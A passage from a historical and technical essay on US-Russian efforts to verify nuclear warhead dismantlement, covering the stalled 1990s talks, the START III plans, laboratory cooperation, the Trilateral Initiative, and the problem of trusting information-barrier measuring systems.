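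Hafemeister thinks that Section 129 of the act could also have complicated an agreement with Russia, because it places restrictions on American nuclear exports to countries that help others acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992, Russia agreed to finish a nuclear power plant at Bushehr in Iran, and in 1995 it agreed to build another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows such sales, but the US government argued that contact with the Russian nuclear industry could help Iran develop weapons.

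Russia's own secrecy laws also applied, so even if American law changed, Moscow would still have had to agree to release what the inspectors measured. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic successor to the KGB, had a strong interest in how much foreigners learned about the weapons complex.

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits who can see warhead designs, because it forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any state without nuclear weapons to make them. Fuller connects this article to the need to keep design information away from anyone who might build an illicit arsenal. An inspector from Sweden or Japan could not lawfully receive a warhead's design, even when working for the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the treaty recognises both the United States and Russia as nuclear-weapon states, so Article I did not stop them from showing each other classified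 measurements.

### The Russian halt

In the autumn of 1995, after an interagency policy review, the Russian government stopped all discussions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords*, a news report from the time, describes the talks as promising at first. American officials suspected that recent personnel changes in the Russian government had contributed to the delay, though technical complexity or a slow bureaucracy could also have explained it.

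Participants and outside observers gave Bukharin and Luongo five causes:

- Russia's presidential election, due in June 1996, distracted officials and made the future uncertain.
- Russian agencies had no adequate process for settling a common position.
- The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the weapons plants, had little interest in the talks.
- The FSB resisted them.
- Senior American officials did not give them consistent attention.

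The election may explain why the talks paused, but not why they failed to resume after Yeltsin won. The attitudes of the ministry and the security service would have outlasted the vote, and the ministry had little to gain from letting Americans into its plants. Matthew Bunn, an American nuclear security specialist whom Hafemeister cites, argues that Washington never offered Russia strategic or financial incentives large enough to overcome its secrecy. He adds that many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own facilities to Russians. Other American experts said simply that the agenda was too ambitious for the time.

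In 1993, the United States agreed to buy fuel made from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, under a contract then worth about $12 billion. Russia came to accept closer monitoring at its processing plants, and Hafemeister reports that an advance payment of $100 million helped to secure this. The United States offered nothing comparable in the talks on warheads and plutonium. Its help with the Mayak facility came closest, and the presidents had tied monitoring to that project in their May statement.

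### How much the law explains

The best evidence that the law mattered comes from comparing the two fissile materials. Specialists thought they could inspect uranium components without exchanging classified information, by weighing them, checking seals and confirming that highly enriched uranium was present. They demonstrated these methods in 1996 at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee and at Tomsk-7 in Siberia, after the official talks had stopped. Inspecting plutonium components would have revealed classified information, and without an Agreement for Cooperation those inspections did not go ahead. But the law was not the only difference, because Russia also had a profitable contract for its uranium.

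The lack of progress on chain of custody suggests that classified information was not the only barrier. Putting a seal on a closed container and later checking that it is intact need not reveal anything about a warhead's design. Negotiators could have worked out at least some of these procedures while the lawyers finished the agreement, but they never got to specifics. Russia's withdrawal stopped work on all five subjects, including those that depended least on classified data.

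The two governments had also agreed in general on how to protect any secrets they exchanged. Bukharin and Luongo say that the Agreement for Cooperation was difficult to negotiate and held up the initiative. But their informants attributed the collapse to four causes in Russian politics or institutions and to a lack of attention in Washington, not to any legal prohibition.

Governments can also release some facts about warheads without a treaty. When Senator Richard Lugar asked, the Clinton administration disclosed how many weapons the United States had dismantled each year from 1989 to 1994. The Senate committee printed the figures, which add up to 8,184. The disclosure suggests that secrecy about numbers was partly a choice. But publishing totals is much less sensitive than letting a Russian inspector measure a plutonium core, and it gave Moscow no way to check the numbers.

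Relations with Britain show how quickly the law could change when American leaders wanted it to. In 1946, Congress cut off the exchange of weapons information with Britain, although British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan agreed to seek closer nuclear cooperation. Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Under it, they have exchanged detailed information about nuclear weapon design, far more than the talks with Russia required.

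Britain was an ally, and the exchange helped both countries build better weapons. American officials had good reason to be more careful with Russia, whose missiles still threatened the United States. Information about how a warhead is built might have helped Russia find its weaknesses. The British case shows that the Atomic Energy Act can accommodate very extensive sharing when both governments think they will benefit, but it does not prove that an agreement with Moscow would have been easy or wise.

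The law seems to have made an unpopular project harder to finish. An Agreement for Cooperation needed sustained work by senior officials in both capitals, and the talks lacked that support. The need for an agreement also gave any agency that disliked the project a way to delay it. Even if the two governments had signed one in the summer of 1995, the Russian ministry and the FSB would still have had to let American inspectors measure Russian plutonium, and there is little sign that they were ready to.

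Hafemeister suggests that no Agreement for Cooperation should be needed to collect a measurement if an information barrier keeps Restricted Data from reaching the inspector. Fuller credits the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment with the first technological barrier to protect warhead design details, and the Energy Department had begun research in the early 1990s on protecting such details during gamma-ray measurements. But in 1995 the working group had no finished machine that both governments trusted. When American and Russian weapons laboratories began discussing dismantlement with each other later that year, they avoided the problem by working on hypothetical cases and models.

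## 1996–2001: the START III plan to count and destroy warheads

At a summit in Helsinki on 21 March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that START III would include measures on "the transparency of strategic nuclear warhead inventories and the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads" (*Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces*, 1997). This went well beyond their 1995 statement. The White House fact sheet, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reductions in Nuclear Forces*, described the measures as a first for a strategic arms agreement.

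The commitment to transparency in inventories implied that each government would tell the other about its stored strategic warheads as well as its deployed ones. The commitment to destruction meant that at least some of the warheads removed from missiles would be destroyed. The presidents said the aim was to make deep reductions hard to reverse and to prevent "a rapid increase in the number of warheads". They did not say how many warheads each side would destroy, or whether inspectors would watch. Bukharin and Luongo report that American officials were unsure what the commitment meant.

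Under the statement, START III would also limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2007. Experts would "explore" tactical weapons and long-range sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles as separate issues. Negotiations would begin only after START II entered into force. The Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, had not yet approved START II.

A year later, in April 1998, Clinton told Congress that officials were developing options for a negotiating position on warheads but had made no decisions. He added in his letter, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clinton Report on US-Russia Helsinki Joint Statement* (1998), that they would not discuss the details with Russia until the Duma had ratified START II.

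### Two stockpiles that neither side would offer

Russia's main interest was the American hedge stockpile. The United States planned to make many of its START II cuts by taking warheads off missiles and keeping both. Each Minuteman III would carry one warhead instead of three, and each Trident II would carry five instead of eight. Bukharin and Luongo worked out where the stored warheads could go if the United States put them back.

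| American forces under START II | Warheads deployed | Hedge warheads that could be added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Minuteman III missiles | 500 | 1,000 |
| 336 Trident II missiles | 1,680 | 1,008 |
| Bombers | 1,316 | 636 |
| Total | 3,496 | 2,644 |

These figures are notional and slightly above the official plan for about 2,500 hedge warheads. Reloading the missiles alone would raise the American total to about 5,500. *START III and the ABM Treaty* (2000) gives the same figure and estimates that reloading would take weeks, with standard equipment and routine procedures. Russia could add only 525 warheads to its SS-19s. The United States also planned to keep about 3,000 more warheads in an inactive reserve, without the tritium gas they needed to work properly.

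*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier negotiators had been able to ignore stored warheads because nobody could use them in a surprise first strike. But if relations broke down over several months, the United States could use the hedge to undo much of START II before Russia could respond in kind. Concern about this was a major reason the Duma had not ratified the treaty.

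Washington wanted to verify non-strategic warheads, of which the United States had about 1,000. Two Russian analysts, Anatoli Diakov and Yevgeni Myasnikov, estimated that Russia had 5,700, while Bukharin and Luongo thought the total could be between 10,000 and 20,000. Some of the difference between these estimates may come from warheads awaiting dismantlement, which Diakov separately put at 4,000. General Habiger, who had recently led the US Strategic Command, complained that Russia had not matched the American withdrawals of 1991 and wanted the issue included in START III.

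Neither government was willing to negotiate over its own stockpile. The whole US executive branch supported the hedge as insurance against a renewed nuclear confrontation. Russian analysts expected Moscow to discuss tactical warheads only if the United States removed its nuclear weapons from Europe and NATO made a binding promise not to station any in new member countries. NATO had indicated it was unlikely to agree.

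At a workshop in Washington in November 1998, which government experts from both countries attended unofficially, some American participants proposed the obvious bargain of trading cuts in the hedge for cuts in Russia's tactical weapons. The Russian participants responded by repeating the two conditions about NATO.

The Helsinki formula suited Russia better than the United States. The U.S. hedge warheads were strategic, so the promised measures could cover them. Most of the warheads that worried Washington were tactical, and the presidents had agreed only to explore measures for those. The United States would have gained some information, since it also knew little about Russia's strategic stockpile. But a treaty that eliminated much of the hedge and left thousands of Russian tactical warheads untouched would have been very hard to defend in Washington.

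Inspectors would also have had trouble telling strategic weapons from tactical ones. Some versions of the American B61 bomb were tactical, one was strategic and another had both roles. Habiger saw Russian strategic and tactical weapons stored together at a site near Saratov. If only strategic bombs counted, a country could exempt a bomb by calling it tactical, and a radiation measurement might not show that the label was wrong.

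### The laboratories' programme

Weapons scientists made more progress than the diplomats. After Russia stopped the official talks in 1995, the US Energy Department approved quiet cooperation between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. Specialists already knew one another from a programme to improve the security of Russian nuclear material. Late that year they met at Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons design centre in the Urals, to discuss dismantling warheads. In 1996 the centre signed a contract with Sandia National Laboratories for a joint study costing about $400,000. One aim was to create informed supporters of transparency among Russian weapon designers.

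The programme had four phases:

1. Preliminary studies
2. Advanced studies
3. Demonstrations in a laboratory
4. A demonstration at a dismantlement plant

By 1998 the work had reached the third phase, and the Energy Department's annual budget for it had grown to $10 million. Representatives of all four Russian dismantlement plants had attended a meeting in November 1997. The following spring, Russian experts demonstrated methods for measuring fissile components, detecting and disposing of high explosives, and destroying warhead casings. They also completed a table-top model of the whole process.

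Many of the specialists favoured a limited chain of custody, with seals, sweeps of the empty disassembly room and template measurements. Inspectors would compare the warhead with a template before disassembly, and its components with templates afterwards, to link the recovered material to that warhead.

In the summer of 1998, the programme's leaders, judging their own work, believed this technology could be ready for use within 12 months of a political decision. Other specialists were less confident. Los Alamos experts described a study in which testers defeated every seal within five minutes when nobody was monitoring it. American laboratory experts had also called their analyses of whether templates could protect design information "still preliminary", and some Russian experts shared that concern. Twelve months may have been a reasonable estimate for building the equipment, but Bukharin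 and Luongo expected security officials and plant managers to want extensive tests at the plants before it was used.

Those tests did not take place as soon as hoped. In November 1998, the Russian security services interrupted the contracts, then slowed them down while government agencies reviewed the programme, a review still unfinished in early 1999. Bukharin and Luongo think the Helsinki statement contributed to this by drawing politicians' and security officials' attention to a fairly obscure research project. The interruption came 20 months after the statement, which makes the connection less certain, though the security services had opposed the earlier talks too.

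The programme continued after the interruption. *Nuclear Weapons* (Barth 1999), a briefing for Congress, reports that the laboratories had signed 36 contracts by mid-1999 and were negotiating more. But Clinton's policy limited how far the laboratories could go before START II entered into force, and Russian officials wanted a formal agreement between the governments before the cooperation went further.

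### One American plant and four Russian ones

To carry out the procedures, each country would have had to open to inspection plants that also maintained the weapons it was keeping. The two countries' systems differed enough that equal treatment would have been hard to define. The estimates below come from Bukharin and Luongo, and the last two rows assume that START III would take effect around 2000.

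| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Plants dismantling warheads | 1 | 4, with work due to stop at 2 by 2003 |
| Typical warhead lifetime | 30 years | 10–15 years |
| Warheads to rebuild each year for a stockpile of 4,000 | About 130 | 270–400 |
| Warheads to dismantle | About 4,000 | About 13,300 |
| Time needed at 1,500 a year | Under 3 years | About 9 years |

The United States dismantled warheads at Pantex, which sent uranium components to Oak Ridge for further work. In Russia, Sverdlovsk-45 reportedly made the nuclear parts of most strategic missile warheads, and another plant, Zlatoust-36, built them into reentry vehicles. If Russia dismantled warheads by reversing these steps, inspectors might have needed access to both plants, and Russia could then have demanded extra access in the United States. Russia would also have faced several more years of inspections after the Americans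 had finished dismantling their excess warheads, with little to inspect in return.

Production was a bigger problem for the Americans. The United States had stopped making plutonium cores on an industrial scale in 1989, and Los Alamos expected to be able to make only 20 a year by 2007. Russia could still produce thousands of warheads a year, although its actual output had fallen below a tenth of the 1990 level. Because its warheads aged faster, it had a legitimate reason to keep rebuilding them. If a plant took in 300 old warheads for refurbishment and sent out 350, inspectors who watched only the dismantlement area would miss the extra 50. To know whether the stockpile was shrinking, they would have to monitor production as well.

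The cost of inspections was modest by comparison. The Energy Department estimated that hosting a first inspection at Pantex would cost $6 million, including new fences, checkpoints and covers for sensitive equipment. After that, hosting 12 visits a year, each by ten inspectors for five days, would cost $2.5 million, about 1 per cent of the plant's annual operating budget of $265 million. The estimate left out the inspection equipment, and including Oak Ridge would probably have doubled the expense. Disruption may have mattered more, since Pantex had to stop all operations whenever foreigners visited.

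Russia was less able to pay. Its plants were larger and farther from their storage sites, and the atomic energy minister complained in September 1998 that the Defence Ministry had paid the nuclear industry nothing for two months. At $100,000 per warhead, the United States could have paid to dismantle 10,000 Russian warheads over five years for $1 billion. It was already spending about $400 million a year to help former Soviet states secure and eliminate their weapons, mostly on missiles, silos and submarines. But American rules required auditors to confirm how Russia used the money, and Russian secrecy prevented them from checking dismantlement work.

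Russia had agreed in 1992 to let Ukraine send teams of three to the Russian plants to monitor, step by step, the dismantlement of warheads removed from Ukraine. This was a partial exception, since international agreements did not otherwise provide for monitored dismantlement. However, the observers had to be officers with practical experience of nuclear weapons, who would probably have learned much less that was new to them than American inspectors would. When the United States offered in 1994 to exchange visits, starting with Pantex, Russia did not accept.

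### Opposition in the Senate and the Duma

Two-thirds of the US Senate would have had to approve any treaty. In September 1997, Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Energy Secretary Federico Peña to oppose dismantling all the warheads that START III would take out of service. "Such a measure would be completely unverifiable," he wrote. He also argued that Russia's record of arms control violations gave little reason to trust it, and that Russia would replace old warheads with new ones while the United States paid for the destruction.

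He was right that replacement was a gap in any plan that covered only dismantlement. Bukharin and Luongo reply that Russia would have little use for new strategic warheads after destroying the missiles to carry them, that its economy made a secret build-up doubtful, and that the United States would still have thousands of warheads in reserve. The argument about missiles is weaker for air-launched weapons, because medium-range bombers could probably carry some of them. Monitoring the production plants would have addressed the concern more directly, but would have required much greater access than either government had accepted.

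The Communist-dominated Duma regarded transparency as a cover for American spying, but it also complained about the hedge. Russia would have needed some form of inspection to confirm that the United States had destroyed its stored warheads, and the Americans would have expected the same access in Russia.

### Waiting for START II

Clinton and Yeltsin had offered START III partly to make START II more acceptable in Moscow. Lower limits would let Russia build fewer missiles to keep up with the United States, and destroying warheads would ease concern about the hedge. But Clinton refused to negotiate START III until Russia ratified START II, hoping to encourage ratification. As a result, the Duma had to decide on START II without seeing what START III would contain, including any concrete limit on the hedge.

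A dispute over missile defence made matters worse. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, and a later protocol limited each country to one site with up to 100 interceptors. The United States wanted to amend the treaty so it could build a limited defence of its whole territory. Russia refused when officials met in Moscow in August 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *Little Progress Made at START/ABM Talks*, Russia also proposed cutting each side to 1,500 deployed warheads, well below the range agreed at Helsinki.

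In January 2000, American negotiators gave Russia a draft amendment to the ABM Treaty that would initially permit 100 interceptors at one site. They argued that Russia could easily overwhelm such a defence, according to documents described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'*. Russia could do so only if it kept a large enough force, which gave Moscow a reason to be cautious about destroying warheads it might later need.

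The Duma finally approved START II on 14 April 2000. Cole's *Russia* (2000) reports that President Putin was ready to begin work on START III but threatened to cancel all the START treaties if the United States broke or abandoned the ABM Treaty. The US Senate still had to approve the changes to START II's deadlines, and the treaty never entered into force. After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia announced that START II no longer bound it. By then the two governments had chosen the much simpler Moscow Treaty.

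### What the presidents' support was worth

The Helsinki statement is the strongest evidence that some people in power wanted warhead verification. The two presidents publicly endorsed verification, and the Energy Department spent millions of dollars preparing for it. In the autumn of 1996, before the summit, the department had already commissioned a study of how to monitor dismantlement at its own plants.

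But each government mainly wanted to verify the other's warheads. Russia's concern about the hedge was serious enough to delay a treaty, and American concern about tactical weapons reached the head of Strategic Command. Neither government was concerned enough to give up its own reserve in exchange. The Helsinki statement did not force them to choose, because it postponed negotiations and left the scope of warhead destruction open. Even after Russia had proposed cuts to 1,500 deployed warheads or fewer, a comparison of the two sides' positions by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow listed the transparency of nuclear arsenals only as "not clear yet".

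The dispute over START II and missile defence was enough by itself to prevent START III, so nobody can know how formal talks on warheads would have gone. The presidents might have found a compromise that their officials had resisted. But if negotiations had opened in 1998, the Americans would have arrived without a position on warheads, and neither side was prepared to accept the obvious trade. Bukharin and Luongo predicted in 1999 that progress would almost surely stop unless the talks eventually covered both the hedge and Russia's tactical stockpile. The two governments' weak interest in warhead measures is much of the reason the Helsinki promise never became a workable proposal. They never had to negotiate over one because the START process collapsed.

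## 1996–2009: measuring systems for classified objects, and the problem of trusting them

Around the time of the Helsinki summit, several teams of American specialists took radiation detectors to the Pantex plant in Texas to find out how much an inspector could learn from a weapon's radiation signature. A review committee had picked the teams after hearing their proposals. Between them, they measured more than 30 complete warheads and warhead components.

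Fuller reports that the teams could clearly distinguish all five types of warhead they measured. They also easily told apart seven types of pit, the core of a warhead's first stage, except for two very similar ones made entirely of plutonium. They distinguished two types of secondary, the separate thermonuclear stage, though from limited data. Identifying an individual weapon by its serial number proved very difficult. One team had evidence that traces of minor isotopes might distinguish individual weapons, but nobody had measured enough components to be sure.

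Sandia built a quick and effective system that compared each reading with a library of spectra from American warheads, and it convinced specialists of the power of template measurement. But the teams were Americans measuring American weapons, so they did not have to worry about a fake reference warhead. They also avoided a problem foreign inspectors would face. If small manufacturing differences made a real warhead fail to match, the host might know exactly why but be unable to tell the inspectors, because the explanation could reveal a design feature. Fuller was still calling for more work on this problem in 2010.

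In the first projects that needed a measuring system for foreign inspectors, the inspectors would be checking plutonium in storage. They did not need to tell warhead types apart, so officials chose to measure attributes.

### Plutonium at Mayak and under the IAEA

One of these projects was the storage facility that the United States was helping to build at Mayak. American officials wanted evidence that the plutonium going into it came from dismantled warheads, which would help confirm that Russia was taking weapons apart. The United States was also paying most of the cost. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the American share had risen from $275 million for two storage buildings to $413 million for one.

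The other project was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in September 1996. They wanted to find a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons while it was still in classified form. The United States had already placed 10 tonnes of enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring, but could withdraw them at will. Material under the new arrangement would stay out of weapons permanently.

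Thomas Shea headed the IAEA's office for the project from start to finish. As Shea recounts in *The Trilateral Initiative*, the parties considered four levels of verification:

1. Accept only unclassified material.
2. Accept classified objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead components.
3. Confirm that the objects were warheads or particular components, including the model.
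4. Start when the warhead came off its missile, or soon after.

They chose level 2, which they considered difficult but achievable. Even complete success would therefore not have authenticated a single warhead.

The parties also had to decide how much cheating inspectors should be able to catch. They assumed that a state could gain a strategic advantage by taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. If one in every hundred containers in a large store were false, inspectors choosing at random would have to measure about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

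The specialists first looked for an instrument that could not pick up classified information, so that nobody would need to hide its readings. They found none, so they agreed instead to put sensitive instruments behind an information barrier.

### One pit, six lights

On 16 August 2000, at Los Alamos, American scientists measured a real pit in front of a delegation of Russian officials. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the system, which tested six attributes. The organisers wanted to show the Russians that a machine could measure a classified component without revealing anything classified, and to convince them that an inspector could fully authenticate such a machine (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*, 1999).

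The pit stayed in its closed container while germanium detectors recorded its gamma rays and eight surrounding banks of detectors recorded its neutrons. A computer then compared the results with the following thresholds, which the designers chose for the demonstration only. Johnson lists them in *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration of an Attribute Measurement*, a set of slides from Los Alamos.

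| Attribute | Condition for a green light |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Characteristic gamma-ray peaks significant at five standard deviations |
| Isotopes | Less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 |
| Mass | At least 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Separated from americium before 1 January 1997 |
| Symmetry | Every neutron detector bank within 15 per cent of the average |
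| Absence of oxide | At least one of two signs of oxide missing |

The mass test combined both kinds of radiation, because gamma rays alone give only a minimum mass. A plutonium-240 nucleus usually releases several neutrons at once when it splits, so the system could estimate the amount of plutonium-240 by counting neutrons that arrived together. The gamma rays gave plutonium-240's share of all the plutonium. If the neutrons indicated 30 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays indicated a share of 6 per cent, the container would hold 30 ÷ 0.06 = 500 grams of plutonium and would just pass.

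The age test relied on plutonium-241, which turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical purification removes the americium and restarts the clock. If one ignores the much slower decay of the americium, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is

2^(t/14.3) − 1.

Plutonium purified on 1 January 1997 would have reached a ratio of about 0.19 by the day of the demonstration, and any plutonium with a lower ratio would have failed. The cutoff date came from an agreement under which the participating countries kept plutonium produced since the start of 1997 out of weapons. Newer plutonium could have come from a warhead only if somebody had broken that agreement.

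No radiation measurement proves that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, the form used in pits, so the designers tested for oxide instead. Alpha particles from plutonium knock extra neutrons out of oxygen, and plutonium oxide also produces a gamma-ray peak at 871 keV. Either sign alone can mislead, because other light elements also release extra neutrons and nitrogen can produce the same peak. The red light therefore came on only if both signs were present.

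Secrecy influenced some of the measurement thresholds. The United States has a public definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia considers its own definition sensitive. Johnson (2000) explains in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* that the designers therefore set the isotope-ratio threshold at 0.1. This differs from the American definition but still excludes plutonium from power reactors, which has a ratio of about 0.25. The designers based the mass threshold on the unclassified fact that every American pit containing plutonium contains at least 500 grams of it. Such a low threshold left ample room for the kind of cheating that Garwin described. The designers had also hoped to test for gallium, which weapon makers add to stabilise the metal, but their equipment could not reliably detect it.

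Before measuring the pit, the operators showed that the system could tell good objects from bad ones. They measured two unclassified samples in an open mode, which let visitors see the data. One was a lopsided arrangement of five plates from an old research reactor. Each plate held about 25 grams of plutonium, about 12 per cent of it plutonium-240, so the arrangement was expected to fail the tests of mass, isotopes and symmetry. The other sample was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, which was expected to fail the oxide test.

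The operators then switched to the secure mode and measured the pit, and the lights showed that it had the declared characteristics. The Russian visitors chose the oxide sample for a repeat measurement in the secure mode, to check that the lights showed the same result. The operators also demonstrated a security circuit that shut the system down when somebody tried to breach the barrier, and invited the visitors to examine the equipment.

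The barrier had several layers. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) called for reducing the classified data at each stage to the minimum the system needed and keeping none of it afterwards. Only the results would leave the enclosure, and nobody could use the display to control the detectors. As few wires as possible would cross the barrier, because each could carry a secret out or let someone tamper with the machine. Inspectors could not bring in uncontrolled detectors, or even the film badges that record a worker's radiation dose.

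The demonstration was more convincing on secrecy than on authentication. The Russians watched Americans use their own machine to measure their own object. They could check the machine's results for the two samples but had to trust its result for the pit. Whiteson and MacArthur had written beforehand that the goals of hiding classified data and convincing inspectors are "generally competing and mutually exclusive".

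### The plutonium that nobody measured at Mayak

MacArthur's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, prepared by Los Alamos in June 2001, specified a simpler machine that the laboratory intended for Mayak. But the two governments had not agreed on what Americans could measure there.

Russian negotiators had accepted measurements that would show the plutonium was weapons-grade, and had offered written pledges that it came from weapons, but they refused to let Americans measure its shape. They also said that Russia would reshape all the components before sending them to Mayak, and it planned to recast the plutonium into 2-kilogram spheres. The Americans asked to take measurements at the plant before Russia reshaped the components. According to GAO, the Russians refused because the United States was not funding any work at that plant,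 and because they worried about what the measurements would reveal. Russia also demanded comparable access to American plutonium stores.

After recasting, the six tests could not establish that the metal came from a warhead. A 2-kilogram sphere of old, weapons-grade metal would meet every threshold used at Los Alamos, even if it came from existing stocks. A machine at the entrance to Mayak would have had the same limitation even if it were perfectly trustworthy.

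In 2003 Russia's atomic energy minister told the Americans that the Mayak storage facility would hold only 25 tonnes of plutonium and no highly enriched uranium. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, put that at about a quarter of the facility's capacity. The facility began accepting material on 11 July 2006. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), a research website, found no sign that the governments had settled the question of transparency, and suggested that the United States might have decided that secure storage mattered more than transparency.

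The Trilateral Initiative came closer to an agreement. By November 2001, the United States and Russia had almost settled a model text that each could use to place material under IAEA monitoring. They had also worked out most of the arrangements to begin monitoring at Russia's Mayak store and at a US store at the Savannah River site in South Carolina.

Support for the initiative had already begun to weaken. In 2000 the two countries made a separate agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium each, which took attention from the initiative. A different team of American officials negotiated that agreement and told the IAEA only when the talks were nearly over. The 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty included the initiative in a disarmament agenda, which George W. Bush's administration then declined to support. Shea considers Putin's government less supportive than Yeltsin's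 had been. In 2002 the parties closed the project. Shea writes in a later conference abstract that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The parties left it to each country to make its own agreement with the IAEA, and neither did.

The working group's final report said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from verifying this material. Mayhew and colleagues blame the loss of political momentum, but they also list unresolved questions about how to authenticate the equipment and what would count as irreversible, and say the parties had developed possible methods only for plutonium. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given that the working group was assessing its own work on a limited task, which did not include proving that anything was a warhead. Shea and Rockwood still think governments could use the model agreement as a basis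 for new ones.

### The Russian machine

Under the Trilateral Initiative, American, Russian and IAEA specialists began designing a measuring system called AVNG, short for "attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays", and work on it continued after the initiative ended. According to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), the United States paid for the final machine and the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built it. The laboratory demonstrated it to a joint audience in June 2009.

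The AVNG tested for plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a mass above 2 kilograms. It filled a shielded room in a secure area that the American observers could not enter. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, spoke to the operators by telephone, and spent the afternoons watching videos of each morning's measurements.

The Americans needed to know that the videos were genuine. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Americans handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. At one point they chose which sample the operators would measure next.

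Over three days, the operators measured plutonium samples with known masses and isotope ratios, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. The system also shut down properly when the operators opened a door in secure mode or cut the power.

Grooves in a container marked its contents as unclassified and allowed the machine to run in open mode. The demonstration included no classified object. To simulate one, the operators filled in a groove and ran the machine in secure mode. They did this with only one sample, which held 1 kilogram of plutonium with an isotope ratio of 0.25 and so should have failed on both mass and isotopes. The machine correctly failed it, which ruled out a fraud in which secure mode always shows green, but not a hidden switch that the operators chose not to use that day.

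In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010), a scientist at Lawrence Livermore, concluded that the project had shown that adversaries could design such a machine together. American and Russian specialists had met twice a year in the early stages and spoken every month. But Luke also wrote that the work took much too long and that many of the people involved left before it was finished, and attributed some of the delay to budgets and policymakers.

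### The last side to handle the machine

Luke describes how to authenticate a measuring system as "an on-going research question". The problem begins with a reasonable concern on the host's side and builds from there:

1. The host worries that a foreign device could record or transmit secrets. It therefore insists on supplying the device, or on examining it in private before it goes near a warhead.
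2. During that time the host could replace a chip or change the software. The inspector cannot watch, because the host does not want to reveal how it looks for leaks.
3. The change could add a hidden trigger. An operator might press buttons in an unusual order, for example, and make the device show green for a fake.
4. The inspector tests the device on known samples. The operator leaves the trigger alone, so the device passes.
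5. When the host presents a supposed warhead, the inspector cannot check the green light against the spectrum, because the spectrum is classified.
6. The host may refuse to let the device leave afterwards, in case it still holds secret data. The inspector then cannot take it apart to look for the trigger.

Safety and security rules at their nuclear plants also give host countries a reason to supply the equipment, even without a dispute over secrets. In 1998 the US Defense and Energy Departments set up a joint group to work on information barriers. One of the group's ten design elements was "host supply", meaning that the host would be the last party to have private access to the equipment.

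One remedy is joint manufacture, in which both sides design the device and watch each other build it, so neither can easily add something at the factory. The AVNG partly followed this approach, although the Americans did not build the machine themselves. Joint manufacture does not help once the host takes the finished device away for its private checks.

Random selection deals with this more directly. Suppose the two sides build ten identical units and the host examines all of them in private. The inspector then picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes five others home to dismantle. If the host has tampered with all ten, the inspector has five chances to find out. If it has tampered with only one, there is a one in ten chance that the inspector picks that unit for the warhead. But this works only if the inspector can recognise a tampered chip, and a flaw in the original design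 would appear in every unit. The inspector also cannot dismantle the unit that measured the warhead, and ten sets of germanium detectors and neutron counters would be expensive.

Simpler hardware would make tampering easier to find. Fuller considers simplicity essential, and the Los Alamos designers tried to keep both hardware and software simple, but they also wanted to use commercial parts where possible, which can work against this aim. A host can't easily rig an ordinary computer before anyone has chosen it, but such a computer contains far more circuits and code than an inspector can check. A custom circuit can be much simpler, but its maker could tamper with it. Later designers tried to use much simpler electronics. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and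 the inspector supply the program that runs on it. The inspector would still need to know that the hardware runs the program faithfully.

Better testing could also help. In a truly blind test, the inspector would have the machine measure an object whose contents the host did not know. Whiteson and MacArthur point out that the host has to account for all plutonium on its territory, so such a test might be impossible. Inspectors could instead use their own instruments to check an unclassified sample from the host, then see whether the machine gave the right answer. This would show whether the machine could work properly, but not whether it would when the host had a reason to cheat.

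All these remedies depend on keeping the device untouched between inspections, usually with seals. But seals need protection too, as the five-minute defeats in the Los Alamos study showed. The laboratory's experts, whom Bukharin and Luongo quote, still wanted inspectors to use seals, but to choose them carefully, attach and remove them by set procedures, monitor them while they were in place, and examine them afterwards for damage. Monitoring would probably mean cameras or electronic sensors, which the host would have to check for leaks of classified information and the inspector for tampering.

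### Whether distrust stopped the measurements

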